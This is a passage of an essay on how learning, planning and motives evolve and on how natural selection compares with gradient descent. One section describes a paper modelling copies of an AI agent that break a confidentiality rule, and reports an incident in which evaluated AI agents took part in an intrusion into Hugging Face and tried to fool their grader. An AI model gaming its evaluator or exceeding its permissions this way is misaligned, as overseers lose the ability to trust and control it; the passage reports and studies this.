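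These drawbacks vary between species, and perhaps between ways of selecting for learning. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on parasitic wasps that researchers bred to form associations quickly. The wasps improved within 10 generations without any change in brain size, and the researchers found only modest trade-offs with traits such as lifespan and number of eggs. A species could therefore lack an ability to learn because the ability would not be useful, even if it would have only small drawbacks.

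Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference*, found that the flies' learning ability could improve even in a constant environment, where a fixed preference should win under the simple model. This is probably because, in the model, the right preference already exists. A population that has just arrived in a new place may not have it yet, and learners can do well in the meantime.

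Learning can speed up or slow down the evolution of an inborn preference, and Mery observed both effects in experiments with flies. A fly with the wrong preference can learn to behave correctly, which slows evolution because selection is less likely to remove its genes. Learning can speed evolution up if a nearly correct preference is useless by itself but enough for a learner to learn the right choice.

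An animal's changing environment also includes other animals. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment by Kawecki and Brian Hollis in which male flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy. Male flies normally have to search for females and fight off rivals, but these males did not. Finding and competing for mates is evidently one reason that fruit flies learn, along with food and predators.

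### Bigger brains in guppies

*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes how researchers in Sweden bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for brain size relative to body size. They started three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs each and split each stock into a line selected for larger brains and a line selected for smaller ones. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after its death, so they let each pair breed at least twice, killed the parents, and kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest relative brain sizes. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

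The larger brains helped with some tasks. Large-brained females did better in a learning test (discussed in Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*), and large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit*). But when 96 females from the seventh generation had to keep relearning which of two options was correct, brain size did not predict the strategies they used. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe also questioned whether the original test showed better learning, but Kotrschal and colleagues dispute their criticism.

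These experiments show that brain size can evolve quickly and that it affects some kinds of learning. Because people chose which guppies would breed, the experiments do not show that natural selection in a river would favour the same change. Evidence on survival is mixed. When guppies from these lines lived with a predator, brain size affected the survival of females but not of males, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*.

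### Reflexes before learning

The fly and guppy experiments all began with animals that could already learn. To study how learning first evolves, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) used Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Lenski and colleagues had evolved logic operations. They found that learning by association evolves only if the environment has two kinds of pattern. Some must be regular enough for simple reflexes to evolve, because the reflexes later serve as parts of the learning system. Others must give an advantage to organisms that change their responses.

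A program that learns from good and bad results also needs a way to tell them apart. Pontes and colleagues observed that an internal system of values evolved along with the behaviour and supplied the reinforcement. Selection had to produce this standard for evaluating responses, but it did not have to specify the right response to every cue.

Ferguson and Ofria (2023) describe associative learning in Avida as rare but evolvable. Like the EQU operation, it can be useful and still hard to evolve. If the environment changes too much from the start, populations may never evolve the reflexes that learning builds on.

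### When looking ahead beats habit

Learners can do well by repeating whatever worked before, but a planner has an advantage when the right action depends on a new combination of details, such as the exact positions of a predator, a bush and a burrow. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used a simulation to find where this advantage would be largest.

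The simulated prey had to cross a grid of cells to reach safety while a predator chased it. The prey always started in the same place, but the predator's starting position varied. The predator could not plan. It pursued the prey aggressively, with some randomness, and when it lost sight of the prey, it kept track of where the prey was likely to be.

One version of the prey planned before every move. It simulated its possible moves and the predator's likely replies, up to a limit of 5,000 states, then took the best move. This let it look only about six moves ahead, because with four directions available at each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves. The shortest route to safety took fourteen moves, for which there are about 268 million sequences, so the prey could not plan the whole route at the start.

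The other version acted from habit. It had a collection of complete routes that had led to safety before, and it favoured those that had gone well. Once it had picked a route, it followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. The planner had discovered these routes, so the habit-driven prey did not start with worse information, and its only disadvantage was that it could not change course along the way.

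In open spaces meant to resemble open water, both versions survived more often when they could see further. Simulating more states while planning also helped more at long range, since a prey that sees the predator early has time to act on a good plan. But habit did about as well as the best planning at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes followed the edges of the space, and a prey can repeat such a route without planning.

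Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. They generated 20 landscapes at each of ten levels of clutter. Habit again did about as well as planning where there were few obstacles, or so many that few routes remained. Planning was clearly better at medium levels of clutter. The planning prey hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of view, and lured the predator to one side before escaping on the other. Prey following a stored route could not do this reliably, because the right move depended on what the predator had just done.

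The planner needed long sight to have this advantage. In the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, a planner with limited sight survived much less often than one with long sight, and no more often than habit-driven prey with long sight. It often lost track of the predator and had to plan for an average of all the places the predator might be.

Mugan and MacIver compared the landscapes with real ones by measuring how unevenly gaps are distributed when seen from above. The landscapes that favoured planning resembled savannas, with patches of open ground and patches of cover. Open water and flat seabeds had too little structure, and coral reefs had too much. Vertebrates' visual range also increased about a hundredfold when they moved onto land, around 380 million years ago. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that this would matter because most things a fish can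 see are already within striking distance, so fish depend on very fast escape reflexes.

The simulation compares strategies under conditions that favour planning, and it does not evolve planners. The prey had a complete map of the landscape and an accurate model of the predator, and the simulation ignored the energy that brain tissue uses and the time that thinking takes. Including these demands would shrink the set of landscapes in which planning wins. Prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ground, and otherwise followed habits, survived about as often as prey that planned at every step, which suggests one way to limit these demands.

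Real animals only partly fit this account. Birds of prey can predict where their victim will run and use trees to ambush it. Many reptiles also live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large brain, or the faster nerve activity that comes with a warm body. In the sea, groupers and moray eels hunt together in ways that look more flexible than reflexes. Planning may not have begun with sight. Early mammals probably found their way by smell, and could have planned routes around fairly stable things such as a predator's den.

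### How many times have complex brains evolved?

Complex brains are less likely to be a fluke if they evolved more than once. Birds, mammals and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) all have large brains for their size and behave flexibly, but whether they count as three separate cases depends on what their common ancestors already had.

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and did not have a large brain like a crow's or a monkey's, so the two lineages enlarged their brains separately. Their forebrains are also built differently, with cells arranged in layers in the mammalian cortex and mostly in clusters in birds. But both lineages began with the same vertebrate parts. The basal ganglia, which support habits, are organised similarly even in lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage is about 560 million years old.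 Mugan and MacIver note that planning in birds also depends on areas that correspond to the mammalian hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

Cephalopods are a better test. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Both lineages inherited neurons and many of the genes for building them from that ancestor, but not a complex brain. An octopus can solve puzzles to reach food, yet most of its neurons are in its arms.

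Complex brains have evolved independently two or three times, so they do not depend on a single unlikely event in our own ancestry. But most of the roughly thirty major animal groups never evolved anything like an octopus's brain. This suggests that complex brains are a fairly repeatable outcome for active animals that already have neurons and live in suitable places. We cannot say the same of human-level intelligence, with cumulative technology and language, because we know of only one case.

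### Hard steps and observer selection

Every observer who studies the history of its own species finds that intelligence evolved there. If intelligence needed five steps, each with a one in ten chance of happening before a planet became uninhabitable, it would evolve on about ten planets in a million. The inhabitants of those ten might conclude that evolution tends to produce intelligence, although it failed to do so on all the others. Since nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failure, our own existence is weak evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve. Philosophers disagree about whether it is any evidence at all, because some hold that existing gives a person reason to favour theories on which there are more observers.

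The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution is a clue to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. He supposed that intelligence requires n hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the period T for which a planet is habitable. Each step is then about equally likely to happen at any moment in that period. On the rare planets where all the steps happen before it ends, their dates are therefore spread out like points placed at random on a line, and the average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1).

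The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening sun may make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. In that total window of 5.5 billion years, one hard step would leave 2.75 billion years remaining on average, and four would leave 1.1 billion. Our late arrival is therefore what we would expect with about four hard steps. Candidates include the origin of life and the origin of complex cells with a nucleus, and the latter seems to have happened only once.

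However, there are other explanations for both facts. Large, active animals need oxygen, and the atmosphere contained little of it for most of the Earth's history. Humans may have arrived late because the conditions for animals arrived late, rather than because any step was improbable. An event that seems unique may have happened several times, with later lineages dying out without leaving traces. Or the first lineage to succeed could have occupied the available habitats and prevented others from getting started. If so, the steps could be quite likely once the conditions are right.

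The intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence that the steps from simple nervous systems to flexible behaviour are not extremely hard. Observer selection does not apply to them in the same way as to our own ancestors, because our existence guarantees that our ancestors passed every necessary step, but humans could have evolved on a planet without intelligent molluscs or birds. This evidence does not cover earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, because octopuses and crows inherited those from the same ancestors as we did. It also does not cover the step from an ape's intelligence to a human's, which no octopus or crow lineage has taken.

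## Which motives does natural selection give to organisms?

Natural selection tends to make animals want things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as food, warmth, safety and mates. It does not seem to have given any animal a general wish to maximise its fitness. Even so, many organisms behave much as if they had this wish, and biologists often predict behaviour successfully by asking what would maximise fitness.

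### Organisms as maximisers

Birds leave fewer surviving young if they lay too few eggs, or so many that they can't feed all the chicks. Selection removes both tendencies, so the remaining birds lay roughly the number of eggs that a fitness-maximising bird would choose, without having to compare the options or know why that number is good.

The biologist Alan Grafen turned this reasoning into mathematics. He started from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which in its simplest form reads:

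change in a gene's frequency = covariance of carrying the gene with number of offspring ÷ average number of offspring

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a population carries a gene, carriers leave 3 offspring each, the others leave 2, and offspring always inherit their parent's version. The covariance between carrying the gene and number of offspring is 0.25, and the average number of offspring is 2.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the rise in the gene's frequency, which is 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since 100 parents leave 250 offspring and 150 of them carry the gene.

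Grafen then imagined a decision-maker who has the organism's options and information and picks whatever maximises fitness. He proved several links between this decision-maker's choice and the equation. If some organisms come closer than others to what the decision-maker would do, genes associated with coming closer become more common. If selection is changing nothing and no possible variant could spread, every organism is already doing what the decision-maker would do.

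These proofs do not show that populations ever reach that point. A population may still be changing, or the better variant may never arise, as happened with the operation EQU in many of the Avida populations.

It is also hard to say exactly what organisms would be maximising. A worker bee usually leaves no offspring, so the quantity has to include her effect on relatives. The usual solution is inclusive fitness, which *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015) describes as the combined effect of having offspring and helping genetic relatives to increase their own fitness. Biologists weight the help by relatedness. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more increases its inclusive fitness, because half of three is more than one.

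Organisms may maximise something other than inclusive fitness. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018), which defends inclusive fitness as a theory about whole organisms, discusses a result by Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens. They found that organisms can be said to maximise another quantity, the "Grafen 1979 payoff", under broader conditions than inclusive fitness. It is roughly the payoff an organism could expect if each relative it dealt with had a chance, equal to their relatedness, of behaving as it does.

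Okasha, a philosopher of biology, has also argued that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to a single goal. Some flowering plants fail this test because they aren't maximising any single thing. Their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a few genes of their own and usually pass to the next generation only through seeds. A mitochondrial variant that stops the plant from making pollen can spread if the plant then makes more seeds, even though the plant's other genes lose one of their two routes into the next generation. Genes that restore the pollen have often evolved in the cell nucleus.

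*The Strategic Reference Gene* takes up a similar criticism from Richard Dawkins, that it may be wrong to assume an organism works on behalf of all its genes. But most of an animal's genes reach the next generation through the same eggs or sperm, and each usually has the same chance of getting in. So whatever helps one gene spread tends to help the others, which is probably why treating a whole animal as one agent works as often as it does.

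### Carrying out adaptations

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is usually the sea, so they do what a fitness-maximising turtle would do. Near a lit road, many crawl inland and die. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides would say that the turtles are executing an adaptation, a procedure that worked for their ancestors, rather than maximising fitness.

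This view conflicts with Grafen's less than it appears to. His results describe the equilibria that selection can reach in a given environment, whereas Tooby and Cosmides describe what produces the behaviour. Both accounts predict what turtles do on a dark beach, but on a lit beach only the procedure the turtles follow predicts their behaviour well. If turtles have goals at all, brightness is a proxy goal for them, as redness was for the maze agent.

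An adaptation can be a reflex, but it can also be an ability to learn or plan, which lets an animal cope with many circumstances that its ancestors never met. The animal will still use that ability to pursue whatever it wants, and selection shaped those wants in past environments.

Van Hateren proposes that each organism does contain something like a representation of its own fitness, an implicit internal estimate that helps to drive its traits towards higher fitness. Such an estimate would presumably have to rely on cues such as hunger or injury, so it could go wrong just as the turtle's response to light does. He also suggests that humans have come to benefit from producing people who resemble them in their traits, whether or not they are genetically related. Populations that did this outcompeted others in his simulations. That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that fitness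 rises more steeply as groups of similar individuals get larger, since groups with similar traits tend to be larger than groups with similar heredity.

### Why have preferences at all?

Fixed responses are simple and often work well, so it is not obvious why selection would produce preferences. The economist Arthur Robson asked in a 2001 paper why nature would give individuals utility functions, which assign higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. He answered that an organism has local information that its genes lack. Brennan and Lo (2011) write in *The Origin of Behavior* that Robson sees utility as an adaptation to repeated choices in a changing environment. On this view, individuals explore their options early on and use a rule of thumb based on utility to decide when to stop exploring and stick with one.

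Suppose a bird can visit one of two bushes each day, and each bush has 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 berries, all equally likely. A bird that always visits the left-hand bush finds 3 berries a day on average. A bird that looks at both bushes and prefers more berries finds 3.8, about 27 per cent more. An inherited rule that specifies which bush to visit could not do as well, because the genes would have to contain each day's berry counts.

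Natural selection can give animals a preference for food, because eating more has led to more offspring over many generations. Only the location of food, such as berries, changes too fast for genetic evolution to keep up, so animals have to learn it. This arrangement fails if the link between food and fitness changes, for example when an animal with a strong taste for sugar suddenly has unlimited sugar.

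A preference for leaving descendants would avoid that problem, but most animals could make little use of it. Offspring arrive months after the meals and escapes that made them possible, and an animal usually dies before its great-grandchildren could be counted. Eating a berry gives it feedback within seconds. A planner could in principle work out which actions would lead to more descendants, but it would need a very good world model to do better than an animal that simply likes eating and dislikes predators.

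### Rewards that differ from fitness

The most useful standard for a learner to judge its results by is often not fitness, or even the thing that directly raises fitness.

A hypothetical young animal has fifty attempts at finding food before winter. In each attempt it picks one of ten kinds of plant at random and then one of ten ways of opening the fruit, and only one combination works. If only eating feels good, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and the animal has about a 40 per cent chance of finding food. If the smell of the right plant also feels good, the animal keeps returning to that plant once it has found it, and searches only among the ways of opening the fruit. Its chance of finding food rises to 97 per cent, although the smell has no nutritional value.

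Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched by computer for rewards of this kind in 2009. They placed a simple learning program in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, but its fitness depended only on how long it spent not hungry. They tried many rewards based on the program's hunger and thirst, and compared how fit it became with each over a limited lifetime. The best reward differed from fitness because it also made the program value not being thirsty.

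Singh and his colleagues later called the search for the best such reward the optimal reward problem. The solution depends on both the learner and its environment. A perfect learner with unlimited time would eventually do as well as possible if fitness were its only reward. A learner with a short life or little computing power benefits from rewards for useful intermediate steps. But if these rewards are too large, the learner may keep repeating those steps at the expense of its fitness, as the animal in the invented example could by spending the autumn smelling plants.

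In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulated world in which rewards evolved. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated the creature's situation as good or bad and stayed the same for life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned to bring about situations that the first rated more highly. Nobody specified what the first network should rate highly, but creatures with unhelpful ratings learned unhelpful behaviour and left fewer offspring. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally lasted longer than those that could do only one.

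### When a whole population shares the same luck

The average number of offspring can be a poor guide to long-run growth when everyone has good or bad luck at the same time, as it was for the insects that always ate plant A. Brennan and Lo study this with a simple model in which each individual lives for one generation, chooses once between actions A and B, and reproduces asexually. Offspring inherit their parent's probability of choosing A, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

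Suppose A yields three offspring in 70 per cent of generations and none in the rest, while B yields three offspring exactly when A yields none. Everyone who chooses the same action in the same generation has the same result. If a type of individual chooses A with probability f, its numbers grow by a factor of 3f in the generations that favour A and by 3(1 − f) in those that favour B. Over many generations, the growth factor per generation therefore approaches:

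(3f)^0.7 × (3(1 − f))^0.3

The logarithm of this expression has a slope of 0.7/f − 0.3/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.7. The fastest-growing type therefore chooses A 70 per cent of the time and multiplies by about 1.63 each generation.

| Probability of choosing A | Average offspring in one generation | Growth over ten generations, seven favouring A | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
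| 50% | 1.50 | 58-fold | 1.50-fold |
| 70% | 1.74 | 131-fold | 1.63-fold |
| 90% | 1.98 | 28-fold | 1.40-fold |
| 100% | 2.10 | Extinct | Extinct |

Individuals that always choose A have the most offspring on average, but they all die out in the first generation when B pays off, so they have only about a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. Choosing each option as often as it pays off is called probability matching.

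A simulation in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) shows that early success can be misleading. Individuals nest either in a valley, where their young survive if it is sunny, or on a plateau, where their young survive if it rains. Three quarters of generations are sunny. Five types start with 10 individuals each. After 13 generations, the type that always chooses the valley numbers almost 16 million, while the type that chooses it 75 per cent of the time numbers about 31,000. It rains in generation 14, and the first type dies out. By generation 25, the second type numbers 174 million.

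This result depends on individuals sharing the same luck. If each individual had its own weather, a large population would never have a generation in which everyone failed, and selection would favour the choice with the better average. In the original example, the number of individuals that always chose A would then grow 2.1-fold a generation, while the number that chose A 70 per cent of the time would grow only 1.74-fold.

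The best probability of choosing A also depends on how many offspring the unlucky action yields. If it yields one instead of none, the best probability rises from 70 to 90 per cent. If it yields two, the type that always chooses A grows fastest. Exact matching is therefore a special case, although some randomness is optimal in a wider range of environments.

Natural selection can favor aversion to risk for the same reason. A type that has 2 offspring in one generation and 4 in the next grows 8-fold, whereas a type that always has 3 grows 9-fold. To match that growth, the risky type would need 4.5 offspring in its good generation instead of 4, since 2 × 4.5 = 9. It would then average 3.25 offspring per generation, and Brennan and Lo describe the extra 0.25 as an evolutionary risk premium. The premium shrinks when the possible loss is small compared with the safe option.

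Brennan and Lo regard probability matching as optimal for the population but not for the individual. Whether this is right depends on how one defines fitness, and they note that Grafen used a different measure. One alternative is to measure an individual's expected share of the next generation instead of its expected number of offspring. In a population that chooses A 70 per cent of the time, numbers grow 2.1-fold when A succeeds and shrink to 0.9 of their previous level when B does. An individual that chooses A can expect 0.7 × 3/2.1 = 1 times the average share, and one that chooses B can expect 0.3 × 3/0.9, which is also 1. Neither choice is better for the individual on this measure, so probability matching involves no sacrifice. Organisms can still look like maximisers here, but only if the observer measures the right quantity.

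The model does not include motives, and Brennan and Lo point out that it does not even require a nervous system. Either an internal source of randomness or a taste that varies slightly between individuals could make them choose A 70 per cent of the time. Selection in the model acts only on what individuals do, so it would not favour one mechanism over another.

Individuals that can sense which action will succeed do better still. In the first example, a type with perfect foresight would triple each generation, so a sense organ that provided such foresight would be worthwhile even if it reduced the number of offspring by 45 per cent. Brennan and Lo define intelligence as any behaviour that is associated with greater reproductive success, and expect it to stop increasing once its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

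The experimental support for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Brennan and Lo cite reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. But Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, write that many species stick to the better option, while humans tend to match. They evolved artificial animals to predict repeating sequences, then gave them a sequence with no pattern. The animals with enough neural capacity to have learned the earlier patterns matched probabilities, while the simpler ones stuck to the likelier option and did better. This suggests that people match because they are looking for a pattern, which seems at least as plausible as Brennan and Lo's explanation for a laboratory task where someone guesses hundreds of times and a wrong guess does not wipe out a population.

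### Copies of an AI agent

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the model to an AI agent that runs as many copies. In each situation, a copy can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a confidential document that a user has requested.

The model has three main assumptions. First, the situation and the rewarded action are drawn anew in each generation, with fixed probabilities. Second, all copies face the same situation, the same action is rewarded for all of them, and only those that took it produce further copies. Third, there are so many copies that the share taking each action equals the policy's probability of taking it. The best policy is then to take each action, in each situation, as often as the environment rewards it.

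If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, a lineage of copies that always completes the task will last five generations on average. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80 per cent of copies complete the task, although each copy then earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time. After 100 generations, a lineage that completes the task 90 per cent of the time will typically be about 1 per cent as large as the fastest-growing one.

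Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The first always completes its task, which is the best policy in a test environment that rewards nothing else. The second gives fixed weights to the task and the rule. If it gives the task any weight, it will almost always send the document when the request is urgent enough, even if humans never reward doing so. The third counts which action earned a reward in each situation. If it starts out undecided and the task is the right choice in 8 of its first 10 encounters, it completes the task 75 per cent of the time, and with more experience this percentage approaches the true frequency.

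A population can behave like the counting agent even if none of its members learn. Suppose it contains many lineages with fixed policies, spread evenly from never completing the task to always completing it. As some lineages grow and others shrink, the population's average behaviour changes exactly as a single counting agent's would, so an observer who saw only the average could not tell whether learning or selection caused the change.

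What the agent has learned can also wear off. Suppose humans rewarded it for following the rule all 100 times it met a situation, and it then moves to a test environment that rewards only the task. It takes 100 further encounters before half the copies break the rule, but someone who checks one copy at each encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can change much faster. If each encounter moves it a tenth of the way towards the behaviour just rewarded, half the copies will break the rule after at most 7 encounters, however long the earlier training was.

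Brennan and colleagues show that these results depend on the assumptions. In the 80 per cent example, if copies that break the rule still produce a tenth as many copies as successful ones, the best share for the task rises to 89 per cent. If they produce a fifth as many, always completing the task becomes optimal. If all copies share a verdict in only one generation in ten and are judged separately in the rest, the best share is 97 per cent. A company that applies one policy to every copy might come close to the original assumption of a shared verdict, but separate judgments by millions of users would not.

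The model also treats the verdict as something the agents cannot influence, so it leaves out agents that manipulate whoever is judging them. Brennan and colleagues begin their paper with an incident in 2026 in which about 700 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident does not show how the agents acquired that behaviour.

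Brennan and colleagues also trained five small neural networks in a simulated version of their environment. Only one came close to matching the reward frequencies, and it did so by learning to predict which action would earn a reward and continuing to train on its whole history. Two others, trained by a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, because this raises the expected reward of each individual copy. In the model, a lineage that did this would die out the first time the other action was the right one.

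## How alike are evolution and gradient descent?

If mutations are tiny and the scoring method never changes, mutation and selection take a neural network along the same path, on average, as gradient descent. Real evolution does not meet those conditions. It also shapes brains only indirectly, through genomes, and it lets many kinds of organism survive together, whereas training usually ends with one network. Evolution and neural networks seem to share a bias towards outputs with short descriptions, but this is not a bias towards simple organisms or simple goals.

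### How random changes can follow a slope

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved the link for about the simplest possible kind of evolution. Each step adds a small random number to every parameter of a single network and keeps the changed network unless the loss rises.

This procedure moves the network down the slope of the loss without calculating that slope. For example, the doubling model from earlier has its lowest loss at w = 2. If it starts at w = 0, a small mutation is equally likely to raise or lower w, but only the mutations that raise w survive, because they bring the model closer to 2. If every mutation changes w by 0.1, w rises by 0.1 half the time and stays the same the other half, so it rises by 0.05 per step on average.

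With many parameters, about half of all small random changes lower the loss. For every one of these that veers to the left of the steepest way down, an equally likely one veers to the right. The sideways movements cancel in the average, so the average change points straight downhill, the same direction gradient descent would take.

The length of the average step depends on the rule for keeping mutations. Under the strict rule, it is about 0.4 times a mutation's typical change to a single parameter, however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues also studied a looser rule, under which a harmful mutation sometimes survives, with a probability that falls as the harm grows. Under this rule the average step is proportional to the slope, as in ordinary gradient descent. In the doubling model the slope is twice as steep at w = 0 as at w = 1, so w would move twice as fast at w = 0.

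To test the mathematics, Whitelam and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a sine wave. The largest had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The researchers trained it by mutation 100 times from the same starting point and averaged each parameter over the 100 runs. The averaged network was essentially identical to the one gradient descent produced. When they made the mutations larger, the two networks no longer matched.

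Any single run is much messier. In a network of that size, the downhill part of a typical successful mutation is only about 1 per cent as long as the whole mutation, and the rest is sideways drift. Mutation is also slow. In a test with 90 parameters, it took an average of ten mutations to match one step of gradient descent, and the researchers had to average 1,000 runs to recover the path clearly.

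### Does the proof apply to real evolution?

*Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by an evolutionary biologist, calls natural selection and gradient descent analogous and cites Oly Sourbut's list of conditions under which the two are equivalent. People disagree about how much proofs of such equivalence show.

Sceptics think the result is close to inevitable. If mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. Any method that tends to keep improvements will then follow the slope on average, so the proof shows little about evolution in particular. Defenders reply that the analogy still has some content, because both processes move systematically towards better scores, as well as being local and involving chance.

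Living populations also break nearly every assumption in the proof:

| Assumption | Living populations | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A given network always gets the same score | Fitness depends on weather, prey, rivals and parasites | A population can chase a moving target without ever getting fitter overall |
| Every parameter can change by any small amount | DNA consists of separate letters, and copying errors can duplicate or delete whole genes | Some big jumps are possible, and some small adjustments are not |
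| There is only one network at a time | Many variants live and compete at once | A population can split into lineages that evolve in different directions |
| Each network has one parent | Sexual organisms combine genes from two parents | Useful mutations from different ancestors can end up in one descendant |

The third row probably matters most. If a ridge has a valley on each side, and lower ground means a better score, gradient descent goes down one side, while a population spread across the ridge can go down both and become two species. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, including those with interacting populations, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

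The sceptics seem right that the proof is not evidence about any particular organism. But it does show that the products of the two processes need not differ just because gradient descent calculates slopes and evolution doesn't. If they do differ, we should look for the cause in what each process scores, what it adjusts and how many of its products survive.

### One score for a whole life

At every step, gradient descent computes a correction for each of the 7,489 parameters in the largest sine-wave network, whereas evolution gets only one number from an animal's whole life, its count of offspring. That count also depends a lot on luck.

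*Playing Atari with few neurons* describes the same contrast in programs that learn to play games. A network trained by evolution changes only between games, based on its total score, whereas other methods can update it at every moment of play. Evolution has matched the best methods on problems that small networks can solve, but it generally does worse when a network has very many parameters.

Because luck plays a large part in which mutations spread, natural selection is poor at fine adjustments. As a rule of thumb, it has little effect on a mutation whose advantage is smaller than one divided by the size of the population. Among 10,000 animals, a mutation that raises fitness by one part in 100,000 spreads or disappears almost entirely by chance. Gradient descent changes a parameter even if its influence on the loss is tiny, and these changes add up over many steps, so we should expect training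 to tune a network's details more finely than selection tunes a genome.

With a single score, bad traits can also spread along with good ones. An animal with one very useful mutation and one slightly harmful one may still leave more offspring than its rivals, and both mutations then become more common. Sexual reproduction gradually separates the two, but asexual organisms pass them on together. Gradient descent can correct one parameter without changing the one next to it.

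On the other hand, evolution can make use of changes that gradient descent would not make. One Avida lineage, for example, reached EQU through a mutation that more than halved its fitness. Gradient descent with small steps would have moved away from the damaged program. It also doesn't change a parameter when small changes to that parameter don't affect the loss, even if a large change would be very useful.

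In practice, engineers estimate the slope from a small random sample of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The sampling adds noise, so a step sometimes raises the overall loss. That makes training a little more like evolution, but training still depends heavily on a fairly smooth route from the starting point to a good solution.

### A genome that builds a learner

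The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits of information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have one bit for roughly every 17,000 connections, so it can't specify the strength of each. It can specify how a brain grows, how it learns and some of what it finds rewarding, but the rest has to come from experience.

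*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) replies to people who expect AI systems to make a sudden leap in ability, because humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks human evolution is a bad guide to AI because two processes were at work in humans. Evolution changed the genome a little each generation, while each brain learned throughout its life. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.

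In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, and the young start again from their genes. Humans pass some of it on by teaching each other. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns is passed on, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He therefore thinks the human leap happened because culture suddenly let people keep some of the vast amount of learning that had been lost in each generation.

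AI training does not waste learning on that scale. Gradient descent works directly on the network that will do the task, and the network keeps what it learns from one step to the next. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer level, but with far fewer than a billion inner steps for each outer one. Pope mentions Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times more computing power at the inner level than at the outer level. Later work performed about as well with almost no inner level.

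The two levels also affect what an organism ends up wanting. Genes can make sweet things taste good, but a child comes to love a particular ice cream by eating it. If the child learns to want something that does not increase its fitness, evolution does not correct this during the child's life. Engineers, by contrast, can watch a network while it trains, and gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produced a bad answer.

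Pope concludes that people's lack of interest in fitness is almost no evidence about whether AI systems will pursue what their developers intended. Defenders of the argument from human evolution often describe humans as a system trained on the savanna and then deployed in cities. Pope objects that ancestral and modern people are different training runs, because a modern brain starts afresh and learns in the city instead of keeping what an earlier brain learned on the savanna.

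This seems right about what people learn but not about what they inherit. The circuits that make sugar rewarding evolved where sugar was scarce and have hardly evolved since, though sugar is now plentiful. That part of the brain can fairly be described as "trained in one environment and used in another." How much this matters for AI depends on whether a trained network contains anything that plays the same role.

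Researchers also disagree about how much of human behaviour comes from learning. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, agrees in his answer to the forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. But he notes that another school of thought, including Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, gives such learning a smaller role. If they are right, genes specify more of what people do and want, and evolution is more like gradient descent than Pope suggests.

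Pope's contrast hardly applies to most organisms. A bacterium learns little or nothing during its life, so its genome determines its responses about as directly as a network's parameters determine its outputs. In this respect, gradient descent is more like the evolution of bacteria than the evolution of people.

Some AI training does have two levels, though on a far smaller scale than Pope's billion to one. Companies often train one network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train another. The scoring network is a bit like an inherited sense of what is rewarding. A language model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, much as an animal learns without changing its genes.

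### Many survivors or one

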